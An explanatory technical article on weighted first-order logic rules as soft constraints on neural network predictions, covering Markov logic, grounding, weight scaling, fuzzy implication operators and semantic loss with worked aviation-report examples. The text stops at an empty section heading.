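# Weighted first-order logic rules as soft constraints on neural network outputs

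## Rules as soft constraints on a neural network's predictions

Weighted first-order logic rules are a way to add written knowledge to a neural network, a program whose numerical parameters are fitted to examples during training. A person writes a rule that always or mostly holds in some field, such as "if a report mentions an engine failure, it also mentions an emergency landing", and gives it a weight, a number that sets how strongly the rule counts. A calculation then shifts the network's output probabilities towards agreement with the rule while keeping them close to their original values. The rule is a soft constraint because an output that breaks it becomes less probable but remains possible. The method belongs to neurosymbolic learning, the field that combines neural networks with logical reasoning. Its applications include judging the sentiment of film reviews, finding names in text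 and sorting aviation safety reports.

### How a classifier produces probabilities

A classifier is a network that assigns labels to an input. Its last layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each label, and a fixed function turns the logits into probabilities. If exactly one label can be right, as when a review is either positive or negative, the usual function is the softmax, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total. The probabilities then add up to 1, so one label can gain only at the expense of the others. If several labels can apply at once, the usual choice is the sigmoid, which works on each logit z alone:

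p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Sigmoid probabilities need not sum to 1, so one report can receive 0.9 for "engine failure" and 0.8 for "bad weather". To get yes-or-no answers, a program compares each probability with a threshold, often 0.5.

The logit of a sigmoid output is the label's log-odds, because the sigmoid converts log-odds into a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 has log-odds of about −2.2. Adding a number c to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^c, which is why rule weights tend to appear inside exponentials.

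### Why separate predictions contradict each other

A layer of sigmoids gives each label a separate probability, with no connection between labels. Multiplying these probabilities to get the probability of a combination assumes that the labels are independent given the input. *Efficient Monte Carlo Methods for Multi-Dimensional Learning with Classifier Chains* (2012) calls this method independent classifiers, and notes that its performance suffers because some labels tend to occur together and others exclude each other. Modelling these dependencies brings no advantage, however, if the measure of success simply counts individual wrong labels. A classifier can therefore predict each label as well as possible and still produce combinations that make no sense.

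Such combinations are common in predictions about road scenes. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, took 22 driving videos in which every marked object carries some of 41 labels, and wrote 243 logical requirements for them, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels, fewer than five million meet all the requirements. The group trained six video models on the labels alone. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of each model's predictions broke at least one requirement. This figure covers missing labels as well as clashing ones, because every object must have at least one agent label and an empty prediction therefore counts as a violation. One of the recurrent models was more accurate than a simpler convolutional model but broke the requirements more often.

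In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial yes-or-no labelling tasks whose data always obeyed a known formula. A standard network that predicted each label separately broke the formula in about 10% of its outputs on harder tasks and about 4% on easier ones. When they added a component that predicts the labels in sequence, each based on the ones before it, the rate fell to about 1% or less, even though the network was never given the formula. Predicting the labels separately evidently caused many of the violations, and a more expressive network can learn some rules by itself with enough data.

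Large language models have the same problem when they answer each question separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, point out that a forecasting system may give a candidate a higher probability of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, even though every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that, across three model families, agreement with implication rules often fell as model size increased.

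Treating labels as independent does not limit what a network can express when the input determines every label. It does when the input leaves some labels uncertain, as *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) illustrates with a self-driving car whose view is partly blocked. Suppose a damaged report leaves two equally likely possibilities: an engine failure with an emergency landing, or neither. Each label then has probability 0.5, and multiplying these probabilities gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, including the two that the report rules out. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that training such a network to obey rules pushes it towards overconfidence, because it cannot represent uncertainty over several valid options.

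### The vocabulary of rules

First-order logic describes objects and the relations among them. A constant names one object, such as report 12, and a variable such as x stands for any object. A predicate is a property or relation, such as EngineFailure. Applying a predicate to arguments gives an atom, such as EngineFailure(x). An atom without variables, such as EngineFailure(report 12), is a ground atom. Ground atoms are the smallest statements that can be true or false, and in a multi-label classifier each one corresponds to one output. A possible world, or outcome, assigns true or false to every ground atom.

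Connectives such as "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒) join atoms into formulas. A rule here is a formula with variables that should hold for every object:

for every x: EngineFailure(x) ⇒ EmergencyLanding(x)

Implication has a narrower meaning in logic than in ordinary speech. The formula A ⇒ B is false only when the premise A is true and the conclusion B is false, so it is equivalent to ¬A ∨ B. It does not mean that A causes B. If the rule is that an engine failure implies an emergency landing, a report without an engine failure satisfies it whatever else the report contains, including an emergency landing for a sick passenger.

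The same formula can play two roles in a neurosymbolic system. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) uses the example of an alarm that should sound if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake. In the first role, the formula defines the alarm. Networks predict burglary and earthquake, and the formula computes the alarm from those predictions as a further layer. In the second role, separate models predict all three, and the formula penalises disagreement among them. The soft rules discussed here play the second role, where the network makes its own estimate of the conclusion and the rule is weighed against that estimate.

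### Hard rules, soft rules and Markov logic

A hard rule gives probability zero to every outcome that breaks it. This suits definitions and physical impossibilities, but few useful statements always hold. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that every human-made label in their videos satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because people disobey it, and even "nothing moves towards and away at the same time", because some labels were wrong. Engine failures do not always end in emergency landings either. A soft rule makes an outcome that breaks it less probable without excluding it.

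The standard way to give this a precise meaning is the Markov logic network, which Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, defined as a set of pairs, each made up of a first-order formula Fᵢ and a real number wᵢ, the formula's weight. Together with a finite set of constants, the pairs determine the probability of every possible world x:

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) )

Here nᵢ(x) is the number of true groundings of Fᵢ in x, where a grounding replaces each variable in the formula with a constant. Dividing by the sum Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before this normalization, each true grounding adds its rule's weight to the logarithm of a world's probability.

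With one object and a single rule R ⇒ S of weight w, there are four possible worlds. The world where R is true and S is false has probability 1/(3e^w + 1), and each of the other three has probability e^w/(3e^w + 1). The probability of S given R is therefore 1/(1 + e^−w), the sigmoid of the weight. This probability is 0.5 at a weight of 0 and 0.88 at a weight of 2. As the weight grows without limit, the probability tends to 1 and the soft rule becomes a hard one. The weight equals the log-odds of S given R in this case, but this no longer holds when several rules share atoms.

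Soft rules can also remain useful when they contradict each other. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single contradiction makes a whole set of hard rules useless. Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers to describe a university department in logic, and the resulting 96 formulas were inconsistent. A Markov logic network still gives a usable distribution over worlds from such formulas, and the weights determine how much each conflicting rule counts.

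### An example with two labels

Suppose a classifier of aviation reports gives one report a probability of 0.9 for "engine failure" (A) and 0.3 for "emergency landing" (B). A rule states that A implies B with confidence 0.85, though the exact meaning of that confidence differs between methods. The rule and its confidence come from Al Machot and Al Machot (2025), who trained classifiers on reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System in *NASP-T*. The two probabilities are invented, and all three numbers are only illustrative.

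If the labels are independent, multiplication gives the base model's probability for each of the four outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Base model p | A ⇒ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.27 | holds |
| A only | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 | broken |
| B only | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 | holds |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.07 | holds |

No outcome except "A only" breaks the rule, but it is also the most likely outcome and the one that a threshold of 0.5 would produce. Whatever the dependence between the labels, "A only" must have a probability of at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, because A and B can both be true with a probability of at most 0.3. Raising the probability that the rule holds above 0.4 therefore requires changing at least one of the two original estimates.

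### Reweighting the outcomes

The central idea is to multiply each outcome's probability by a factor that shrinks as its weighted violations grow, then renormalize so that the probabilities again add up to 1. In symbols, the adjusted distribution q is

q(y) = p(y) · exp( −Σ w · v(y) ) / Z

where y is an outcome, v(y) is the violation of one grounding (here 1 for "A only" and 0 otherwise), w is that grounding's weight, and the sum runs over all groundings.

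If the weight gives a factor of one half, "A only" drops from 0.63 to 0.315. The four numbers then total 0.685, and dividing each by that total gives 0.39 for both, 0.46 for "A only", 0.04 for "B only" and 0.10 for neither. The probability of an emergency landing rises from 0.30 to 0.44, and the probability of an engine failure falls from 0.90 to 0.85. An implication makes its conclusion more probable and its premise somewhat less probable. The three outcomes that satisfy the rule keep their proportions to one another because the rule treats them all the same.

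A hard rule has infinite weight, so it multiplies the probability of any outcome that violates it by zero. This eliminates "A only" and raises the probability of an emergency landing to 0.81. If the aircraft landed normally, that would be a bad mistake, because no evidence in the report could make the correct outcome possible again.

The usual measure of how far q has moved from p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

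KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under q to its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and exchanging q and p generally changes its value. With natural logarithms, halving "A only" gives a divergence of about 0.06, and removing it gives about 0.99. The factor is exponential because that form minimizes the sum of the KL divergence and the expected weighted violation.

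### Where the method comes from

The parts of the method existed before anyone applied them together to deep networks. The weighted formula inside an exponential comes from Markov logic (2006), which builds its distribution from the rules alone, without a neural network to start from. If p gives every outcome the same probability, the reweighting formula reduces to a Markov logic network. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, supplied the idea of staying close to an existing model while constraining the expected values of chosen features, for example that a sentence should contain at least one verb on average over its possible taggings. They showed that the nearest distribution to meet such constraints is the model's own distribution times an exponential factor. Probabilistic soft logic, which Bach, Broecheler and colleagues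 (2015) set out in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, lets atoms take any truth value between 0 and 1. This makes finding the most probable assignment a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently, whereas the same search over strictly true or false atoms is intractable in general. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, combined these ideas. They scored rules with soft truth values, projected a deep network's output towards the rules as in posterior regularization, and trained the network on the result.

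### Where a rule can act

A rule can be applied through the training loss, the number that training is meant to minimize. Al Machot and Al Machot add a penalty to the loss whenever the network assigns a higher probability to a rule's premise than to its conclusion. The penalty shapes the network's parameters, but the finished classifier does not check its outputs against the rules. It can therefore violate a rule on a new report even if the average penalty was low in training.

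A rule can also act through a teacher model. At each training step, Hu and colleagues compute the adjusted distribution q from the current network, then update the network both to predict the true labels and to imitate q. The teacher is the network's own output corrected by the rules, so it changes as the network improves. After training, a user can use the network alone, which requires less computation, or keep applying the rules to its output.

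Rules can also be applied to the final prediction. The network stays as it is, and a separate step corrects each output, either by reweighting the outcomes or, for hard rules, by searching for the nearest output that satisfies them all. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that this suits companies that want to make an existing model meet requirements without modifying it, even if the model is a black box to them. This correction can guarantee that no output breaks a hard rule, if the program can evaluate the rules on every new input. A designer can also combine it with a rule in the training loss, as Giunchiglia and colleagues did in some of their models.

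## Grounding: from one rule to many constraints

Grounding is the process of replacing a rule's variables with items from the data, and each resulting constraint is also called a grounding. The number of groundings determines how much computation a rule requires and how strongly it acts on each prediction.

### The procedure, with advisors and students

Bach and colleagues illustrate the input to probabilistic soft logic (PSL) with a program that predicts which professor advises which student. The first part of the input lists the constants and their types. Alexis and Bob are professors, Claudia and David are students, all four are also persons, and there are two subjects, computer science and statistics. The second part declares the predicates and the type of each argument:

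- Advises(Professor, Student)
- Department(Person, Subject), closed
- EnrolledInClass(Student, Subject, Professor), closed

The values of a closed predicate are all known in advance. An open predicate, such as Advises, can have unknown values, which the program predicts. The third part lists the observations: Alexis advises David, both professors belong to computer science, and both students belong to statistics. An unlisted atom stays unknown if its predicate is open and gets the value 0 if its predicate is closed. A missing record for a closed predicate therefore counts as a false statement, which is a risk with incomplete data. Only three of the example's 20 ground atoms are unknown: whether Alexis advises Claudia, whether Bob advises Claudia, and whether Bob advises David.

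A rule from the same paper, with a weight of 1, links advising to departments:

Advises(p, s) ∧ Department(p, d) ⇒ Department(s, d)

The program substitutes every correctly typed combination of constants into the rule. Two professors, two students and two subjects give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groundings. Without types, any of the six constants could fill each of the three places, which would give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 groundings, including meaningless ones such as statistics advising Bob.

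Four of the eight groundings concern statistics. Neither professor belongs to that department, so the premise is false and these groundings hold whatever the program predicts, which means it can drop them. The other four concern computer science. Neither student belongs to that department, so the conclusion is false and each grounding holds only if the professor does not advise the student. The observation that Alexis advises David already breaks one of these four, but that penalty is the same for every prediction and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. This leaves three groundings, one for each unknown atom, and each makes advising across departments less probable.

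The inferences a rule supports thus depend on which facts are observed. Bach and colleagues describe this rule as passing department membership from advisors to their students, which it can do only if the students' departments are unknown. If the departments are known, the rule instead gives information about who advises whom.

Each remaining grounding gets the weight of the rule it came from, so there is only one weight per rule to set by hand or learn, however large the dataset is.

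### Network outputs as atoms

The advisor example contains no neural network. Pryor, Dickens and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPSL*, extended PSL with predicates whose values come from one. In their example a network identifies the animal in a photograph, and other information, such as a caption or the time and device of capture, suggests that two photographs show the same animal:

Neural(image1, species) ∧ SameEntity(image1, image2) ⇒ Class(image2, species)

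With two images and three species, the rule has six groundings. In one of them, if the network labels the first image "cat" and both images show the same animal, the second image also belongs to the class "cat". The network runs first, and its probability for "cat" becomes the value of the ground atom Neural(image 1, cat). SameEntity is observed, and Class is the unknown the program predicts. Because the network's probability enters the penalty as a number, training can send an error signal back through the rule to the network's parameters.

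The network's estimate and the final prediction are separate atoms here, so the program needs another weighted rule to keep them close. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in a program that solves Sudoku puzzles with handwritten digits. A soft rule of weight 1, with its own groundings, equates the classifier's value for each cell and digit with the final value. A hard rule forbids conflicting entries.

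### How the number grows

If every variable can take any of n values, a rule with k variables has up to n^k groundings. The hard Sudoku rule has two variables for cells and two for digits, so with 81 cells and nine digits it has 81² × 9² = 531,441 groundings. But a conflict requires the same digit in two cells that share a row, column or box, and each cell shares one with only 20 others. That leaves 81 × 20 × 9 = 14,580 groundings, less than 3% of the total.

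A rule that Hu and colleagues used for finding names in text shows the same growth. Names at corresponding positions in a list usually belong to the same category, so if "Juventus" is an organization in a numbered list, "Barcelona" in the next line is probably the football club and not the city. One way to write this is

Counterpart(x, a) ∧ Category(a, c) ⇒ Category(x, c)

With 100 names and four categories, there are 100 × 99 × 4 = 39,600 groundings, excluding pairs of a name with itself. If the names form twenty lists of five and each name is paired only with the four others in its list, 100 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 groundings remain. Hu and colleagues also avoided the factor of four for the categories by comparing all the category probabilities of two names in a single grounding.

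### Keeping the number manageable

The remedy that takes the least computation is never to generate the groundings that the facts already satisfy. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), which combines the outputs of several classifiers through logical rules, builds only the groundings that could influence the result, without changing the solution. A program that starts from the 400 known counterpart pairs avoids the time needed to list all 39,600 groundings and then delete most of them.

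A designer can also restrict the candidates by declaring fewer atoms. Bach and colleagues ground a rule about chains of friendship among three people. The rule has three variables, so there are 27 possible substitutions, but the permitted atoms exclude friendships between a person and themselves, which leaves only six groundings. Excluding atoms is harmless when they are meaningless, but if a designer excludes pairs merely because they look unlikely, the rule cannot correct any mistakes among them.

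Another remedy is to leave out a grounding that the current predictions satisfy, since it adds no penalty, until some change might violate it. *Tuffy* (2011), which presents a system that runs Markov logic on a relational database, describes how the earlier program Alchemy did this. Alchemy kept in memory only the groundings that could be violated by changing atoms whose values had already changed during the search. Because adding groundings one at a time is slower than adding them in bulk, Alchemy also looked one step ahead. It found the groundings at risk, treated all their atoms as changeable, and then looked for groundings at risk again. This method saves less when more atoms change, and it saves little for a rule that most of the predictions violate.

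A program can also ground only what a single query needs. In *Programming with Personalized PageRank*, Wang, Mazaitis and Cohen (2013) introduced a logic that builds a small, approximate grounding for each query. They found that the time to build it did not depend on the size of the database.

Neural networks usually train on small random batches of examples, so a rule that links two examples can act only when both are in the same batch. Hu and colleagues trained on 14,987 news sentences. With random batches of 50, two given sentences would be together only about 0.3% of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore put related examples into the same batch, and broke some links at random when a group was too large. Breaking links weakens the rule for names in large groups, because fewer groundings act on each name.

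### What the choice of groundings costs and gains

In *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI*, Castellano, Gori and colleagues (2025) measured how much the selection matters. They had systems predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as relations between entities. One rule is that if x is in w, and w is in z, then x is in z. A query such as whether France is in Europe fixes x and z but leaves w open, so exhaustive grounding tries every entity as w.

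Two numbers, width and depth, limit the search for groundings. Width is how many atoms in a rule's premise may be absent from the known facts, and depth is how many rule applications may follow one another. At width 0 and depth 1, the program accepts a grounding only if the whole premise is known. At width 1 and depth 2, one premise atom may be unknown if a further application of a rule can derive it. For a chain-shaped rule with n variables over C entities, the number of groundings per step grows in proportion to C raised to the smaller of the width and n − 2. At width 0 this factor is 1, so the count depends only on the known facts.

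On a small graph of countries and regions, Castellano and colleagues removed facts so that the answers needed one, two or three steps. Grounding to depth 1 was enough for one-step questions, but only depth 3 let every system answer the three-step questions well. But exhaustive grounding gave smaller average gains over a purely neural model than the selective methods did. They attribute this to irrelevant atoms, and cite a theoretical bound on a network's error on new data that rises with the size of the grounded graph. The bound is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

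Exhaustive grounding was infeasible on the workstation used for the experiments for the two larger graphs in the table below. Kinship has only 104 entities but 48 rules. WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, has 40,943 entities, so a single rule with three variables could have about 69 trillion groundings. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks multiplied by 100, where a reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in a ranked list. SBR applies the given rules strictly, R2N learns how to combine the atoms that a rule connects, and DCR lies between them.

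| Graph | System | Score, width 0, depth 1 | Score, width 1, depth 2 | Training hours, first and second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | SBR | 86.9 | 87.7 | 2.5 and 12.0 |
| Kinship | DCR | 90.1 | 90.1 | 4.6 and 4.5 |
| Kinship | R2N | 94.0 | 91.8 | 2.7 and 13.6 |
| WN18RR | SBR | 44.0 | 44.7 | 6.1 and 18.8 |
| WN18RR | DCR | 44.2 | 45.6 | 7.3 and 20.7 |
| WN18RR | R2N | 44.2 | 44.1 | 5.7 and 20.1 |

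The neural model without rules scored 85.9 on Kinship and 42.7 on WN18RR, after less than 20 minutes of training on each. The fastest grounding therefore supplied most of the benefit. The larger one usually took three to five times as long, added at most 1.4 points and lowered R2N's Kinship score by 2.2 points. The group mentions averaging over five runs only for the countries graph, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. These systems pass predictions through the rules as extra network layers instead of reweighting outcomes, so the scores are weak evidence about soft constraints. The growth in the number of groundings affects both designs.

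### Why a weight does not carry over to data of another size

In Markov logic, the effect of a weight also depends on the number of groundings. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks* (Weitkämper, 2021) shows that the log-odds of one ground atom, given the values of all the others, equal the total weight of the groundings that hold if the atom is true minus the total weight of those that hold if it is false. Call this difference δ. If a network with independent labels supplies the starting probabilities, the log-odds become δ plus the network's logit for the atom. As the atom occurs in more groundings, δ can grow while the logit stays the same.

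Suppose each neighbour that agrees on a category adds 0.5 to a name's log-odds. Two such neighbours add 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, while twenty add 10, which multiplies them by about 22,000. If the network gives the category a probability of only 0.001, two neighbours raise it to about 0.003 and twenty raise it to about 0.96. The rule and its weight are the same in both cases, but the longer list has enough agreeing neighbours to override the network's prediction.

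A weight fitted to small datasets can therefore be far too strong on large ones. In *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) tested this on artificial populations in which friends tend to have similar smoking habits. People befriended members of their own group with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.1, so a person had about 16 friends in a population of 100 and about 121 in a population of 1,000. The researchers learned weights on populations of 20 to 100, then predicted who smoked in populations of 50 to 1,000, given all the friendships and half of the smoking habits. Ordinary Markov logic did as well as the alternatives on small populations, but its performance fell sharply as populations grew.

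Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, proves that under mild conditions, even with a tiny positive weight, the distribution concentrates on a set of worlds that would have almost no probability if all worlds were equally likely, as the number of objects grows. A high weight does not guarantee that a rule holds everywhere. If the rule is that no object is linked to two others, raising its weight on a fixed set of objects brings the probability of no violations towards 1, but adding objects at any fixed weight brings it towards 0.

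### Summing or averaging

The calculations so far sum over groundings. The obvious correction is to average instead, so that twenty neighbours together have no more influence than two. Mittal and colleagues did something similar, dividing each rule's weight by the largest number of groundings in which any one of its atoms can occur. With this change, performance in their smoking test declined much less on large populations. An earlier method, from 2010, used datasets of several sizes to learn how weights should vary with size, but it performed poorly in the same test.

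Dividing a rule's weight by one number cannot suit every atom in the rule, as Weitkämper showed with the formula P ⇒ R(x). Let P mean that an airport is closed and R(x) that flight x is late. P appears in the groundings for all flights, but each R(x) appears in only one. With no other information, the odds of a closure are ((1 + e^−w)/2)^n for n flights. At a weight of 1, the probability of a closure is 41% with one flight and 2% with ten. It tends to zero as flights are added, because every on-time flight makes a closure less likely. As it does, the rule stops affecting delays, and each flight's probability of being late approaches one half, whatever the weight.

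Dividing the weight by n fixes the first problem, and the probability of a closure settles at about 38%. But each delay now depends on a weight of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, so its probability still tends to one half. Weitkämper avoids this conflict with directed models, in which a rule influences only its conclusion and one divisor is enough. However, such models cannot easily represent mutual influence, as when each of two friends affects whether the other smokes. Koponen knows of no rescaling that works for Markov logic in general, but proves that for some simple networks the original weights keep their influence at any size.

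Whether to average or sum depends on what the rule is about. Weitkämper gives the example of a student's lessons. Averaging is appropriate for how effective the teaching was, which depends on the proportion of good lessons. A sum fits better for whether the student can read at all, because enough good lessons will teach the skill however many bad ones there were. A sum also treats each neighbour as separate evidence. If twenty names in a list all have the wrong category because the network misread the same heading, the sum counts one mistake twenty times.

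PSL lets users choose whether to average when they write a rule. In one rule from Bach and colleagues, a person should not be more extroverted than the average of their friends. The rule has one grounding per person and itself divides by the number of friends, so it constrains a person with a hundred friends as strongly as a person with two. Averaging over groundings would be a poor choice for a rule where one breach is serious, because a single violation among 1,000 groundings would add a penalty of only a thousandth of the weight.

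## Scoring how far a prediction violates a rule

In a single outcome every ground atom is true or false, so a grounding either holds or fails, and its violation is 0 or 1. A network instead outputs probabilities, such as 0.9 for "engine failure" (A) and 0.3 for "emergency landing" (B), which classical logic cannot score. Fuzzy logic treats these probabilities as degrees of truth and calculates the rule's truth value from them. A probabilistic approach adds up the probabilities of the outcomes in which the rule holds. For the rule A ⇒ B in the running example, these methods give violations between 0.60 and 0.70. Although the scores are close, they can affect the network very differently during training.

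### Fuzzy operators

Fuzzy logic gives every atom a truth value from 0 to 1 and replaces each connective with a function of those values. The table shows three common families of functions, where a and b are the truth values of A and B. All three compute "not A" as 1 − a and agree with classical logic when the values are 0 or 1.

| Family | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |
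| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares two standard ways to define implication. An S-implication rewrites A ⇒ B as "not A, or B" and evaluates it with the "or" of the chosen fuzzy logic family. An R-implication takes the largest truth value t for which "A and t" is no truer than B, so it equals 1 whenever A is no truer than B. In the Łukasiewicz family, the two definitions give the same function.

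| Implication | Type | Truth value of A ⇒ B | Violation at a = 0.9, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | both | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.60 |
| Reichenbach (product) | S | 1 − a + a · b | 0.63 |
| Goguen (product) | R | b/a if a > b, otherwise 1 | 0.67 |
| Kleene–Dienes (Gödel) | S | max(1 − a, b) | 0.70 |
| Gödel | R | b if a > b, otherwise 1 | 0.70 |

PSL uses the Łukasiewicz family, so the violation of an implication is max(0, a − b), where a is the truth value of the premise and b that of the conclusion. This is called the distance to satisfaction in PSL. Al Machot and Al Machot apply the same expression to their classifier's probabilities. Aditya, Yang and Baral (2018), in *Explicit Reasoning over End-to-End Neural Architectures for Visual Question Answering*, give the general form for a rule with several atoms. Each atom in the conclusion contributes its truth value to a sum, and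 each atom in the premise contributes 1 minus its truth value. The distance is 1 minus this sum, or 0 if the result is negative.

Under this formula, rules with long premises have little effect on uncertain predictions. Suppose a rule has three atoms in its premise, each with a truth value of 0.6. Their conjunction is max(0, 1.8 − 2) = 0, so the rule counts as fully satisfied even if the conclusion has a value of 0. The product family gives the same premise a value of about 0.22, so the rule still counts as violated. Adding conditions to a PSL rule to make it more accurate therefore also weakens it wherever the network is unsure.

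### Why a truth value is not a probability

Fuzzy logic was designed for vague statements such as "this person is tall", which can be true to degree 0.7 even for someone who knows the person's exact height. A probability of 0.7 that a report mentions an engine failure expresses uncertainty about a statement that is either true or false. The fuzzy truth value of a combined statement depends only on the truth values of its parts, whereas its probability also depends on how often the parts are true together. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of an event with a probability of 0.5. "The event happens or the event happens" has the same probability, but the Łukasiewicz "or" gives it a truth value of 1.

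Some of the fuzzy scores nevertheless correspond to limits on a probability. In the running example, the probability of "A only" is between 0.60 and 0.70. It reaches 0.70 when landings without an engine failure are as likely as possible given the two predicted probabilities. The Łukasiewicz violation equals the lower limit, the Kleene–Dienes violation equals the upper limit, and the Reichenbach violation of 0.63 is the probability if the labels are independent. The Gödel violation has no such interpretation. For a premise at 0.6 and a conclusion at 0.3, it is 0.7, which is higher than the probability of the premise itself.

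A Łukasiewicz violation of zero means only that the two probabilities could be consistent with the rule. If both labels have a probability of 0.5, the score is zero, but the true probability of a violation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

PSL uses this score despite its optimism because it makes finding the best assignment a convex problem, which multiplying probabilities does not. Bach and colleagues also cite a guarantee that Goemans and Williamson proved in 1994. If a program sets each atom to true independently, with probability equal to the atom's soft truth value in the best assignment under Łukasiewicz scoring, the satisfied groundings carry on average at least 63.2% of the greatest total weight that any true-or-false assignment can satisfy. The guarantee rises to 75% if the program first moves each probability halfway towards 0.5.

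### Adding up the outcomes: semantic loss

The probabilistic method lists the outcomes, discards those that break the rule and adds up the rest. In the running example this gives 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the violation is 0.63. This calculation is weighted model counting, since logicians call an outcome that makes a formula true a model of it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned it into a training penalty, which they define up to a constant factor:

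semantic loss = −log Σ_y ( Π_{i true in y} pᵢ · Π_{i false in y} (1 − pᵢ) )

The sum runs over every outcome y that satisfies the rule, and pᵢ is the network's probability for label i. The loss for the example is −log 0.37, or about 0.99. This equals the KL divergence from applying the rule as a hard rule, because the hard rule removes "A only" and divides each remaining probability by 0.37.

Xu and colleagues prove that only this function and its multiples meet a list of requirements. For example, making a rule stricter must never reduce the loss, and a rule that fixes a single label must have the same loss as an ordinary training label. When two rules concern separate sets of labels, their combined loss must also be the sum of their separate losses. This last requirement builds independence into the definition, so the proof gives no separate reason to assume it.

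The number of outcomes can double with every label, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Xu and colleagues instead convert the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. In this circuit, the inputs of an "and" gate never share an atom, and the inputs of an "or" gate can never be true together. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition then gives the exact probability in one pass, and a second pass gives the gradients. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit, but building the circuit is intractable for some rules. A fuzzy score needs only one pass through the formula as written.

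### Equivalent formulas with different scores

The rule A ⇒ B is logically equivalent to A ⇒ (A ∧ B), which here reads "if a report mentions an engine failure, it mentions both an engine failure and an emergency landing". The longer version raises the Łukasiewicz violation from 0.60 to 0.70 and the Reichenbach violation from 0.63 to about 0.66. The Reichenbach violation changes because it is computed with products, which treat the two occurrences of A as if they were separate events. The Kleene–Dienes violation stays at 0.70, but only because B is less true than A here, which gives A ∧ B the same value as B. With values of 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, it would rise from 0.1 to 0.4.

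Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the product operators give the same result as semantic loss if no ground atom appears more than once. This condition fails when two rules share a premise. Suppose A also implies a third label, C, which has a probability of 0.3. Multiplying the truth values of the two rules gives 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14, but the probability that both hold is 0.18 if the labels are independent.

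Łukasiewicz logic can give equivalent formulas opposite scores. Suppose a rule says that exactly one of three labels applies, and each label has a value of 1/3. The rule can be written as "at least one label applies, and no two apply together." Every part of this formula has a truth value of 1, so the rule is scored as fully satisfied. The rule can also be written as a list of the three permitted cases, each with one label that applies and two that don't. Each case has a truth value of 0, so the rule is scored as fully violated. Weighted model counting gives 0.44 for both versions, because equivalent formulas are true for the same label assignments.

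Xu and colleagues found this sensitivity when they tried PSL's operators on images of handwritten digits, where exactly one of ten labels is correct. They tested two formulas. One gave a constant score and the other gave scores that varied by less than 0.01, so neither could guide training. This is weak evidence against PSL because one of the two formulas printed in their appendix describes exactly two labels instead of one.

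### What the independence assumption loses

Semantic loss does not depend on how a rule is written, but it requires a probability for every outcome. It computes these by multiplying the label probabilities, which discards any information about which labels occur together. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) uses the same product.

The damaged report described earlier leaves two equally likely possibilities, both labels or neither, so the rule A ⇒ B is certain to hold. But multiplying the correct label probabilities gives a violation of 0.25. The network can reduce this only by lowering the probability of an engine failure or raising that of an emergency landing. The evidence supports neither change, and either would make the network overconfident. The Łukasiewicz score is correctly zero here, but it would also be zero if the two possibilities were an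 engine failure alone and an emergency landing alone. The rule would then have a 50% chance of being broken.

The same pressure towards confidence can be useful when only one answer is possible. Suppose a softmax gives three classes a probability of 1/3 each. Although the softmax already treats the classes as mutually exclusive, semantic loss treats their probabilities as independent and gives a penalty of 0.81. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the penalty is 0.04. The loss therefore favours confident predictions even on unlabelled images, and Xu and colleagues used it to train image classifiers with few labels.

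### Complying by lowering the premise

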